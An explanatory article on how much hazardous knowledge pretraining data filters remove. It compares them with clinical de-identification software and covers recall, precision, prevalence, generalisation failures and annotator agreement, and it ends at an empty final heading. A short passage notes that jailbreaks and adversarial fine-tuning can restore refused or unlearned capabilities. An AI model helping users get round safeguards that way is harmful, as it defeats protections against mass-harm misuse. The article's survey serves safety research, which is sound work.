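# How much hazardous knowledge can pretraining data filters remove?

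## What does a pretraining filter do, and why compare it with clinical de-identification?

A pretraining filter finds and removes chosen material from a body of text before a developer trains a language model on it. Developers filter out material such as duplicates, pornography and private data. A growing number also filter out hazardous knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. No filter finds everything it should. How much gets through, and how much harm it could do, are still open questions, and detailed experiments on them began only in 2025. Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Before they share medical notes with researchers, they remove details that could identify the patient, and people have been measuring what the removal software misses for decades.

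### How a model picks up knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large collection of text called the pretraining corpus. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Starting again is therefore expensive for a developer who later discovers that the corpus contained material that should have been left out.

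A language model stores facts in its weights during training because they improve its predictions. For example, a model that has stored where someone was born can better predict the next sentence about that person's birthplace. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly which facts a model could have seen. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. They then made no progress for a while before they began to attach particular facts to particular people. The models could still supply the facts when tested on sentences worded differently from those in training, so the weights held more than copied sentences.

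A fact may appear in many documents in many wordings, and if a filter removes only some of them, a model can still learn the fact from the rest. Models are less likely to learn rare facts, but they still learn some. In *LMEnt* (2025), a project that traces what models know back to their training text, models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times.

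### How a filter decides

Most pretraining filters score each document by how likely it is to belong to the unwanted material, and delete those that score above a chosen threshold. The best-documented example is in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They worked with proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that researchers remove and test in place of the hazardous kind. Their proxy was the biology covered by WMDP, a public multiple-choice test, and they had a set of scientific papers that experts had already sorted into proxy material and general biology.

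Their filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted telltale terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, and pruning these left a blocklist of 6,178. The filter then checked every document in the corpus against this list by simple string matching. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two listed terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to the second stage, a small text classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier read long documents in chunks, and the filter deleted a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

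In the final phase of pretraining, which used a smaller and more scientific collection of text, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 raised the share of documents removed from 2.02% to 4.96%. The lower threshold deletes any document that the classifier gives at least about a 1% chance of being proxy material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter this aggressively because they preferred losing harmless text to leaving proxy text in. They also tried the blocklist without the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus.

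Researchers at Anthropic built a similar filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six kinds of scorer for it (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). A large model following written instructions did best on their test documents, but running it over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used a far smaller model for the scanning. Every filter needs a scorer cheap enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents, and that scorer is usually not the most accurate one available.

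### Why remove knowledge before training

A developer could instead train the model on everything and teach it afterwards to refuse dangerous requests. Nearly all developers do teach refusal, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge in its weights. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. If the developer has publicly released the weights, users can also train the model further on examples they choose. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning when it is done to restore a removed capability.

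Other methods, called unlearning, try to erase knowledge from a finished model, but their record is poor. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, summarise earlier work in which jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning restored the lost capability using negligible resources. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start from the premise that unlearning is quick to undo and that filtering the corpus is more durable.

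Filtering is therefore useful because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the O'Brien experiments by the research group that led them, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it has not learned the subject. The argument is strong, but it covers only what is in the model's weights. A filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone supplies, and further training can restore the missing knowledge.

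It is hard to tell how far developers act on the argument. Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from several developers and found no precise details of what they had removed, how, how much, or with what effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share their filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer gains from having such text in its corpus. For now, most of what outsiders know comes from research models much smaller than commercial ones.

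### Recall, precision and prevalence

Five terms describe how well a filter works. *Prevalence* is the share of all documents that belong to the target. *Recall* is the share of those target documents that the filter removes, and a target document it leaves in is a *miss*. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that belong to the target. The *threshold* sets the trade-off between recall and precision, since lowering it makes the filter remove more of the target but also more harmless text.

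O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of about 98% for their blocklist on test documents. The table below uses 98%, the blocklist's removal rate of 8.42%, and the size of their main corpus, rounded from 409,935,485 to 410 million documents. The two prevalences are illustrations, since nobody knows the true figure.

| | Prevalence of 1% | Prevalence of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents in the corpus | 4,100,000 | 4,100 |
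| Target documents removed (98% recall) | 4,018,000 | 4,018 |
| Misses | 82,000 | 82 |
| All documents removed (8.42%) | 34.5 million | 34.5 million |
| Precision | about 12% | about 0.012% |
| Misses as a share of the remaining corpus | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 4.6 million |

Recall is the same in both columns, but one corpus keeps a thousand times as many target documents as the other. A developer who reports only "98% recall" therefore doesn't reveal how much hazardous text the model was trained on. Precision, by contrast, is worse when the target is rare, because almost everything the filter deletes is harmless. In the right-hand column, it deletes about 8,600 documents for each one it was meant to find.

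The more realistic column depends on what the developer is looking for. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the O'Brien filter removed 0.94% of the main corpus, which roughly suggests that about 1% could be plausible for a topic as broad as WMDP biology. Text that would really help someone build a weapon is presumably far rarer.

The 98% recall may not hold across the corpus. Recall is measured against reference labels, the human or machine judgements of which documents are targets, and the labelled documents may not resemble the corpus. More than a third of the documents in the O'Brien test set were targets, which is why the blocklist's precision there, between 44% and 58%, is so much higher than any in the table. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write some. When they added the scorer that performed best on this synthetic text as a second check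 on the real corpus, the filter stopped reducing the model's harmful knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### De-identification in hospitals

De-identification means removing or replacing details in health records that could reveal who the patient is. In the United States the rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, usually called HIPAA. Guidance from HHS, the federal health department, sets out two ways to comply. A hospital can have an expert judge the risk of identification, or it can use the method known as Safe Harbor and remove 18 types of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

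- names
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan and account numbers
- certificate and licence numbers, vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses
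- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

In a database, much of de-identification consists of emptying the right columns. The rule also covers free text, which is harder. Doctors and nurses write discharge summaries and progress notes in ordinary language full of abbreviations, and the HHS guidance gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. People can remove identifiers by hand, but Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, cite an average of 87 seconds per note, which is too slow for an archive of millions.

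Meystre and colleagues reviewed 18 systems that de-identify clinical notes automatically, using methods similar to those of pretraining filters. Most of the systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written patterns, which need few labelled examples but take experts months to build and often work poorly at a different hospital. Newer systems learned from notes in which people had marked the identifiers, and many combined the two approaches. Researchers score a system by comparing its output with the human markings, so recall here is the share of marked identifiers that the system removed. A system with low precision also removes text that doesn't identify anyone. Researchers call this over-scrubbing, and it can remove the medical content that made the note worth sharing.

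### Setting the two side by side

Developers already combine de-identification and filtering in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, lists scrubbing personal information and filtering sexual content as parts of the same corpus clean-up, with detection tailored to individual harms still to come. The parts of a hazardous-knowledge filter correspond roughly to those of clinical de-identification as follows.

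| Clinical de-identification | Pretraining filtering |
|---|---|
| Identifier, such as a name or date | Passage of hazardous knowledge |
| Clinical note | Document in the corpus |
| Identifiers marked by human readers | Reference labels from experts or from other models |
| Identifier left in the note | Hazardous document left in the corpus |
| Re-identification: someone works out who the patient is | Regained capability: the model can help with the hazardous task after all |
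| Over-scrubbing of medical content | Loss of useful science |

This argument still needs to be tested. Recall measured on hospital notes may not carry over to web pages, and some rows fit better than others.

A clinical de-identification system removes the name and keeps the rest of the note, whereas O'Brien's and Chen's filters discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford's method is closer to de-identification because it works on single tokens, and in one version it replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker.

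Missed items also lead to harm differently in the two cases. A single surname left in a clinical note can be enough to identify the patient to anyone who reads it. A hazardous document left in the corpus reaches users only through the trained model, and it may have little effect on that model because it is mixed with everything else in the corpus. In both cases, other material is usually available. Someone trying to identify a patient can use news reports and public records, and someone trying to restore a capability can train the model on new documents. A count of misses is therefore not enough to estimate the risk in either case.

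The biggest difference is in the first row of the table. Identifiers form a fairly closed list. The eighteenth item is a catch-all, and HHS warns that a hospital must also remove a detail such as "former president of the State University" if it knows that the detail identifies the patient. But the other seventeen types cover most of what a system has to look for, and what counts as a telephone number doesn't change from one hospital to another.

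Hazardous knowledge has no such list. The O'Brien blocklist of 6,178 terms included ordinary words such as "bioinformatics", because dangerous biology shares its vocabulary with the rest of biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that curating a corpus is deceptively difficult, partly because harm depends on context and partly because the internet contains many languages. It also leaves open whether a model could learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous text, in which case some of the target would not be in any particular document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty for filters. People checking a clinical note for a missed telephone number will usually agree on whether it is there, but biologists may well disagree about whether a page of a virology textbook belongs to the target.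 Until they agree, nobody can say what 98% of the target would be.

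## How completely do clinical systems remove identifiers?

Since 2006, good clinical systems have removed about 94% to 99% of identifiers from notes like those their developers worked with. The same kinds of system have removed between 46% and 78% from another organisation's notes. Identifiers are easier to remove than hazardous knowledge.

### From hand-written rules to neural networks

*Development and evaluation of an open source software tool for deidentification* (Beckwith, Mahaadevan and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that removes identifiers from pathology reports, which are doctors' descriptions of tissue samples. The program first takes the patient's name and record numbers from the report's header and deletes them wherever they recur in the text. It then uses 50 hand-written patterns to find dates, addresses, and names next to markers such as "Dr". Finally, it compares each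 word with a list of about 101,000 personal and place names from US census data.

The team tested the program on 1,800 new reports, 600 from each of three hospitals, and pathologists read every report before and after processing. The program removed 3,439 of 3,499 identifiers, a recall of 98.3%. Recall at the three hospitals was 98.0%, 94.7% and 99.0%. The hospital with 94.7% recall had the fewest misses, 18, compared with 20 at the hospital with 99.0%. Its recall was lower because its reports contained far fewer identifiers. Only one of its 18 misses was of a type that HIPAA requires hospitals to remove.

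Nursing notes are harder to de-identify because nurses type them at the end of a shift, with non-standard abbreviations, misspellings and little grammar. In *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008) combined name lists and patterns with checks of the surrounding words, so that an unfamiliar word after "daughter" could count as a name. They refined the software on 2,434 notes containing 1,779 identifiers, where its recall was 96.7%, and estimated a recall of 94.3% on 1,836 new notes. The second figure is less certain because reviewers searched the new notes only for identifiers that the software had left in, and the team assumed that identifiers were as common there as in the first set. The software did better than the average clinician working alone, but the team still advised against publishing notes that only the software had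 cleaned.

Scores from separate studies are hard to compare, so researchers began to hold shared tasks, in which several teams run their systems on the same notes. The US research project i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran the first for de-identification in 2006, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007). The organisers took 889 discharge summaries from one hospital network and replaced the real identifiers with invented ones. Seven teams built their systems on 669 of the summaries and were tested on the other 220. Most of the invented names were not in any dictionary, and the organisers named some patients and doctors after diseases or treatments to test whether the systems could tell a name from a medical term.

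The best systems had F-measures above 98%. The F-measure combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Beckwith's 98.3%. Nearly all the systems learned from the labelled summaries, usually with some hand-written patterns added. The one system that used only rules did worse than most. Recall varied more between systems than precision did, which suggests that the teams found it easier to avoid deleting ordinary text than to catch the last few identifiers.

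The 2014 i2b2 task used 1,304 records from 296 patients and a longer list of targets, with 30 subtypes including professions. *A hybrid approach to automatic de-identification of psychiatric notes* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports a top F-measure of 93.6% and a median of 81.2%. Some of the targets were harder to find, so the lower scores don't mean that the systems had become worse. A profession, for example, can appear as "dancer", "danced" or a whole phrase about leading a team, and no pattern covers them all.

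The learning systems of that period relied on clues that people had chosen, such as whether a word had a capital letter. Dernoncourt and colleagues instead built a recurrent neural network, which processes a note in order and learns useful clues from data. Lee and colleagues report that it scored higher than the best earlier systems. Small changes in spelling affect it less because it processes individual characters as well as whole words.

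More recent systems start from a language model pretrained on general text. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) further trained BERT, a small language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, to mark people's names. The resulting model found 97.7% of the words that belonged to names in the 2014 i2b2 test notes.

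Large language models such as ChatGPT could in principle remove identifiers without labelled notes, which would suit a hospital that has none. Meldau and colleagues did not test one, and they wrote that its performance would need to be compared with that of a dedicated system. They also warned that such a model might change the medical content, because it writes a new version of the note instead of marking words in the old one.

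### What happens on unfamiliar notes

Nearly all the scores so far come from test notes similar to those used to build the system. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019) points out that most studies train and test within a single institution. Of the 18 systems that Meystre and colleagues reviewed, only three were tested on a varied mix of documents. The usual test documents were discharge summaries and pathology reports, which are tidier than most of what a hospital stores because doctors often dictate them with a reader in mind.

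*Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) reports the most direct test of how such systems perform elsewhere. The team ran five existing systems with default settings to see whether any would reach 90% recall and 80% precision. The test set was 225 notes from the US health service for veterans, drawn from a sample of its 100 most common note types and containing 5,416 identifiers.

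In the test by Ferrández and colleagues, the best system, a rule-based one called MeDS, removed 78% of identifiers. Beckwith's program, which had removed 98.3% from pathology reports, removed 65% in this test, and Neamatullah's removed 64%. The two machine-learning systems, both trained on the 2006 i2b2 summaries, removed 46% and 49%. These figures are generous because they count an identifier as found if the system marked even one character of it.

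Recall fell partly because the veterans' labels defined identifiers more broadly. They included the names of health-care units, even generic mentions such as "the clinic". These made up 27% of the identifiers, and no system found much more than half of them. Without these names, the recall figures for the remaining types imply roughly 72% for Beckwith's program and 80% for Neamatullah's. The labels also counted times and days of the week as dates, which may explain some of the remaining fall. But a drop from 98% to 72% is too large for definitions alone to explain.

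Performance transferred much better for patients' names, which are the worst identifiers to miss. MeDS found 99% of names and Neamatullah's software found 98%, though Beckwith's program found only 83%.

Neamatullah and colleagues had already shown one reason why a system loses recall when it moves to a new site. When they removed their software's lists of local towns, hospitals, staff and patients and left only generic lists, recall on the same notes fell from 96.7% to 83.4%. Recall for locations fell from 97% to 37%, while recall for patients' names hardly changed. A name usually follows a title or a word like "husband", and those clues are the same everywhere. When staff refer to a hospital by its initials, there is no such clue, so the software needs those initials on its lists to recognize them.

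The organisers of the 2016 CEGS N-GRID shared task built this problem into the contest. They chose psychiatric notes, which no earlier task had used, and first asked teams to run their existing systems on 600 of them without seeing any labels. The team of Lee and colleagues came second. Their system had trained on the 2014 i2b2 records, and its F-measure was 92.0% on the 2014 test notes but 74.5% on the psychiatric ones, where its recall was only 66%. The organisers then released the labels for those 600 notes. The team rebuilt the system around them and scored 90.7% on the remaining 400. (Other researchers can no longer repeat this test. According to *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing* (2024), the 2016 notes are out of circulation because of privacy concerns.)

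Pretraining a language model on general text doesn't solve the problem. Meldau and colleagues applied BERT to reports sent to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health workers in the United Kingdom report suspected side effects of medicines. When fine-tuned only on i2b2 hospital records, BERT found 66% of the name words in these reports. Adding 467 labelled Yellow Card reports to the training data raised this to 87%, still about ten percentage points below its recall on the i2b2 records.

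In each of these cases, labelling some of the new material recovered part of the lost performance. The two learning systems' scores on the veterans' notes rose to 70% and 76% after the systems trained on notes from the same collection. This remedy suits a hospital, which produces the same kinds of document year after year, better than a pretraining filter, because a corpus contains far more kinds of document than anyone can label. The scores on unfamiliar notes are probably a better indication of how such a filter would perform.

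### Which identifiers the systems miss

Some weaknesses show up in 2006 and again in 2024, although the methods changed completely in between.

Misspelled names are one kind of identifier that these systems miss. Beckwith's program removed every correctly spelled patient name in its 1,800 reports but missed seven misspelled ones. All seven came from one hospital, whose staff copied the name on each specimen container into the report. A misspelled name matches neither the header nor a list of names, so a program can detect it only from the surrounding words. Neamatullah and colleagues tried adding a spell-checker to an early version of their software, but it found few additional identifiers and greatly increased the number of ordinary words removed by mistake.

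Systems that learn from examples also have trouble with rare types of identifier, because they need enough examples of each. Lee and colleagues got their lowest scores on types with few examples, such as fax numbers and email addresses, and their system missed kinds of identification number that appeared only in the test notes. Written rules do better on rare types, since a person can describe the format of a social security number without having seen many. All three rule-based systems found all 16 social security numbers in the veterans' notes, while the two learning systems found 56% and 87%.

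An overall score can hide such failures. Dates and identification numbers made up 59% of the 5,245 identifiers in the 2006 i2b2 test, while 119 were locations and three were ages over 89. A system that missed all of those locations and ages but found everything else would have had a recall of almost 98%.

Short words are also harder to find. After the extra Yellow Card training, BERT found 94% of name words longer than three characters in the Yellow Card reports, but only 75% of shorter ones, many of them initials. With training on hospital records alone, it found 95% of the long words and 21% of the short ones, so all of the improvement came from the short words.

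Local writing habits also cause programs to miss identifiers. Beckwith's program missed 15 ages because one hospital wrote "y.o." for "years old". It missed a medical record number because of unexpected spaces, and ten specimen numbers because the outside hospitals that issued them all used different formats. Some specimen numbers also look like medical terms, such as "CD-34", which could be a specimen or a protein. The developers fixed the "y.o." problem as soon as they saw it, but they saw it because they had read all 1,800 reports. A fourth hospital would have had different habits, which they would have had to find in the same way.

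BERT failed to mark one full name of Indian origin in a Yellow Card report. Meldau and colleagues replaced it with other names, including other Indian names, and BERT marked nearly all of them. BERT also marked the missed name when they moved it into a different report. The miss seems to have come from that particular name in that particular report, so adding the name to the training examples might not prevent the next miss.

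### Counting by word, by identifier or by note

Recall also depends on what counts as one item. The i2b2 organisers scored systems both by word and by whole identifier. A system that removes "Mary" but leaves "Smith" gets half the credit when scored by word and none when scored by identifier, because identifier scoring requires the right type and both ends of the phrase. Identifier scoring can therefore penalise a system that leaks nothing. If the labels mark only "08" in "08/97", for example, removing the whole date counts as an error.

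The scoring method can change a result a great deal. On the unseen psychiatric notes, Lee's system had a recall of 66% by the strict method and 76% when the team counted single words and ignored their type. In the veterans' notes, MeDS found at least part of 78% of the identifiers but fully covered only 32%. Counting by word can also make harmless leaks look serious. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* (McMurry, Fitch and colleagues, 2013) reported that more than half of the words its system missed were the word "of" in hospital names.

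Hospitals release whole notes, so it matters how many notes still contain an identifier. Suppose a system has a recall of 98.3% per identifier and a note contains 20 identifiers. If misses were independent, the chance of missing at least one identifier in the note would be 1 − 0.983²⁰, or about 29%. With a recall of 94.3%, the figure for Neamatullah's new notes, it would be 69%.

Misses are not independent, because identifiers in the same note tend to share whatever makes them hard to find. A doctor who writes dates in an odd format does so throughout the note, and a system that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. The missed identifiers are therefore concentrated in fewer notes than the formula predicts, with more in each. BERT missed 24 name words in the Yellow Card reports, all of them in just 13 reports. If the misses had been independent and the names spread evenly,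 about 22 reports would have been affected.

The number of identifiers left in a note depends at least as much on how many it originally contained as on the system's recall. Beckwith's test included 241 reports on cases sent in by other hospitals, which were full of outside names and numbers. Recall was nearly the same in these reports (98.0%) as in reports on in-house cases (98.6%). But the reports on outside cases averaged 7.5 identifiers each, compared with about one in the in-house reports, and had almost ten times as many missed identifiers per report.

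The Yellow Card study shows how far apart the different counts can be for a single system on a single set of documents:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Name words that the system removed | 155 of 179 (87%) |
| Reports with names in which it removed every name word | 58 of 71 (82%) |
| Reports that leaked part of a name, out of all reports | 13 of 5,042 (0.26%) |
| Reports that leaked a direct identifier, out of all reports | 1 of 5,042 (0.02%) |

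The last row depends on the judgement of one expert, who read all 13 reports with leaks. The expert thought that one leak, the full name described above, would probably identify the person by itself. Two others might do so when combined with other details in the report, and the remaining ten probably would not. In three of the 13, it was doubtful that the leaked text was a name; in one, the text was "Person A". The percentages in the last two rows are small as much because of the reports as because of the system, since 98.6% of the reports contained no names before processing.

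Pretraining filters have a similar problem. If 20 documents in a corpus explain the same hazardous technique, a filter with 98% recall would miss at least one of them about a third of the time, assuming independent misses. But the misses would probably cluster here too, because documents that describe a technique in the same unfamiliar vocabulary, or in a language the filter handles badly, would tend to get through together. The filter would then remove some techniques completely and leave others almost untouched, and we could not tell from its overall recall which ones remained.

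### Recall gained by removing too much

A system can always raise its recall by deleting more. McMurry and colleagues did this because the ethics board overseeing their work had told them recall mattered most. They compared doctors' notes with 10,000 published medical articles, reasoning that a word common in the articles is unlikely to identify a patient. On the 2006 i2b2 test notes, their system reached 98% recall at 62% precision. In the original contest, it would have come first in recall and last in precision.

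They also tested a version of their system that used only part of speech, capital letters and word length. It had a recall of 96%, because identifiers are almost always nouns or numbers. Most of the difficulty is in telling identifiers apart from other nouns and numbers, which in a medical note include diagnoses and test results.

Beckwith's program over-removed even more by this measure, since only 42% of the phrases it deleted were identifiers. It removed 2.6 harmless phrases per report. Neamatullah's software had a precision of 75%, and the word it most often deleted by mistake was "MAE", nurses' shorthand for "moving all extremities" and also a first name. Neamatullah's team thought the notes remained readable. More than a third of the wrongly deleted items were numbers, and most of those were measurements also stored elsewhere in the hospital database.

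Neamatullah and colleagues describe an older program by Berman that kept only common connecting words and medical terms from a standard vocabulary, and replaced everything else with asterisks. Hardly any identifiers could remain, but the notes were hard to read. Berman later wrote a version that kept about 200,000 approved word pairs. Its output was more readable but still lost a lot of useful text.

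Precision alone is a poor measure of how much legitimate text a system deletes. McMurry's discharge summaries averaged 520 words, of which 39 belonged to identifiers. With 98% recall and 62% precision, a system would delete about 38 of those 39 words and another 23 legitimate ones, or roughly 5% of the legitimate text. In the Yellow Card reports, BERT had a lower precision, 55%, but wrongly deleted only 0.05% of the legitimate words because names were so rare that it made few deletions.

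Whether the deleted words carried medical meaning matters more. The expert in the Yellow Card study judged that about one report in 160 had lost clinically relevant information. Meldau and colleagues also cite work in which training other medical software on de-identified notes did not reduce its performance unless the de-identification had low precision.

The last gains in recall tend to reduce precision the most. When Meldau and colleagues added hand-written rules to BERT, recall rose from 87% to 88% and precision fell from 55% to 26%. But the rules caught a doctor's surname that BERT had missed even though it came right after the title. The team thought the rules might be worth using for that reason alone, because users would lose trust in a system that made such an obvious mistake.

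### Is there a ceiling?

Recall can have a ceiling below 100% only if the notes must remain usable, since deleting everything gives a recall of 100%. The best results on familiar material are close together. Beckwith's rules reached 98.3% in 2006, McMurry's decision trees 98% in 2013, and Meldau's language model 97.7% for names in 2024. But these studies used different notes, looked for different types of identifier and counted them differently, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

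The remaining errors suggest a gradual slowdown in improvement more than a fixed limit. A few common patterns account for most identifiers, and systems learn those quickly. Diagnostic Imaging's *de identification challenge spurs automatic schemes* reports that one team in the 2006 contest spent four hours adapting an existing tool and got an F-measure of 96.6%. Further tuning raised it to 97.4%. Many unusual cases remain after that, each with its own cause, so fixing one does little for the others. At some point the labels also become a limit, because annotators miss identifiers too. Meldau's annotators could not always decide whether a pair of letters was someone's initials.

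Human review can raise recall above what the software achieves alone. Meldau and colleagues suggest having someone read every report in which the system flags a possible name, since a report with one name often has more. In their test, this would have meant reading about 3% of the reports. It would have helped only partly, because BERT found at least one real name in 63 of the 71 reports that had any, so up to eight of the 13 leaking reports might never have been reviewed. A drug-safety agency can read 3% of its reports, but 3% of the 410 million documents in the O'Brien corpus would be about 12 million.

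## How can missed material be counted when annotators disagree?

One person searching clinical notes for identifiers misses about a fifth of them. Researchers who make reference labels therefore need several people to read each note, and even then a few identifiers are missed by every reader. Developers of pretraining filters have the same problem, and they also have a harder one, because experts may disagree about whether a document is hazardous. Statistical methods can estimate how much material every annotator missed, but they work much better for common targets than for rare ones.

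### How many identifiers people find

The clearest figures come from an early version of the nursing notes that Neamatullah's team later used to refine its software. Douglass, Clifford and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database*, hired 11 hospital doctors to mark identifiers in 2,646 notes. They paid $50 an hour, with a $200 bonus for the best performer in a group of six. Three doctors read each note independently, and another clinician then reviewed everything they had marked. The team then ran a simple program to look for identifiers that all the doctors had overlooked. The resulting reference labels contained 1,776 identifiers.

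| Doctors whose marks were combined | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 94% | 81% | 98% |
| Two | 89% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Three | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

A fourth reader checked some of the notes but did not improve the results further. The program then found another 2%. Its recall alone was only 85%, lower than that of two doctors together, but it missed different things than they did.

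Each extra reader costs as much as the first but finds fewer new identifiers. At the pace and pay that Douglass and colleagues report, one doctor costs roughly 70 cents per identifier found. A second doctor costs about $4 per additional identifier, and a third costs about $13.

Other readers have done worse. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014), seven people marked the same 350 sample documents from many medical specialties. A single person's recall averaged 66%. Combining all seven people's marks raised recall to only 92% and lowered precision from 82% to 61%, because each person also added wrong marks. The F-measure was highest with two people. These readers were still in training, and they had more to look for than Douglass's doctors did, including names of health-care units and medical terms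 that contain a person's name.

South's team also tested whether a de-identification program could help annotators by marking likely identifiers in advance. Two-thirds of its suggestions were wrong. Annotators who started from them agreed with one another less than those who started from plain text, and they worked no faster. South and colleagues warn that if the suggestions were more accurate, annotators might come to trust them too much. For the 2006 i2b2 contest, a program marked the summaries first, and three annotators then corrected the labels one after another. The organisers published no agreement figures. Annotators who can see each other's marks aren't independent, so their labels can't be used to estimate how much they all missed.

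*Annotating longitudinal clinical narratives for de-identification* (Stubbs and Uzuner, 2015) reports that individual annotators of the 2014 i2b2 records had an average F-measure of 92.7% when scored by word against the final labels. The annotators had helped make those labels, so the figure probably overstates how well two of them agreed with each other.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this is nearly useless when the target is rare. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, a study of de-identification software, two annotators agreed on more than 99.99% of words, yet the second found identifier words that the first had missed, an average of 39 per 500 notes. Almost every word in a clinical note is obviously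 not an identifier, so two people will agree on those words even if they label the rest carelessly.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a study with a British police unit, shows how much difference correcting for chance makes. One pair of coders agreed on 92% of 1,774 images, but both flagged only 42% of the images that at least one of them flagged. If the two flagged equally often, each flagged about 9.8% of the images. Two people flagging 9.8% at random would agree on 82.3% of images, nearly always because neither had flagged them. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.823) / (1 − 0.823), or about 0.55, matching the study's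 figure. The researchers set 0.61 as the lowest acceptable value, and only four of their ten pairs reached it.

Kappa is awkward to use on clinical notes because it requires a count of the phrases that neither annotator marked. An identifier can be one word or several, so this count has no definite value. Researchers therefore often use the F-measure, treating one annotator's marks as the reference for the other's.

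Neither measure detects mistakes that both annotators make. For *Carrier-free self-assembled nanodrugs in cancer therapy*, a review of medical research, two assessors sorted 43 studies into two grades and agreed on every one, which gives a kappa of 1. When they rechecked the sources, they found that two of the grades were wrong.

### Oversight and difference of opinion

Two annotators can disagree because one of them overlooked something, such as a telephone number, and pointing it out ends the disagreement. They can also disagree about what belongs to the target, which rereading the passage won't resolve. Both cases lower the agreement score by the same amount. Adding readers will catch more oversights, but a difference of opinion requires a clearer definition of the target or an admission that its boundary is vague.

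Annotators disagree over clinical labels mostly because they overlook things. The doctors in Douglass's study missed many identifiers, but the reviewing clinician rejected very little of what they marked, so their precision was 98%. If they had disagreed about what counts as an identifier, the reviewer would have rejected many more of their marks.

Annotators still disagree about some cases even when they work from a legal list. In *The Challenges of Creating a Gold Standard for De-identification Research*, Browne, Kayaalp and colleagues describe labelling 21,849 records at the US National Library of Medicine. They had to decide whether "July" alone counts as a date, and whether "Christmas" does. A title such as "Mrs." reveals little, but "Adm." might reveal more because there are few admirals. Doctors who assess a child's bone age refer to "Greulich and Pyle", two real people who are neither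 patients nor staff. The team left such names unlabelled, so a program that removed them scored lower on precision.

Agreement depends heavily on how clearly the categories are defined. In *De-identifying Swedish clinical text*, three annotators of patient records had an average agreement of only 65% (F-measure), but the team had deliberately defined the categories loosely to see what kinds of identifier would turn up. In *A pseudonymized corpus of occupational health narratives for clinical entity recognition*, two annotators of Spanish records reached 86% overall, with 95% for full dates, 83% for occupations and 61% for locations.

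One way to separate carelessness from real disagreement is to have the same person label the same items twice. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a collection of French online comments, an annotator who relabelled 500 comments matched their own earlier labels 97% to 98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the first on about 90%. Carelessness would lower both figures, so most of the gap is probably real disagreement about what counts as toxic. The first annotator had also marked nearly 10% of the comments "maybe".

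### Do experts agree on what is hazardous?

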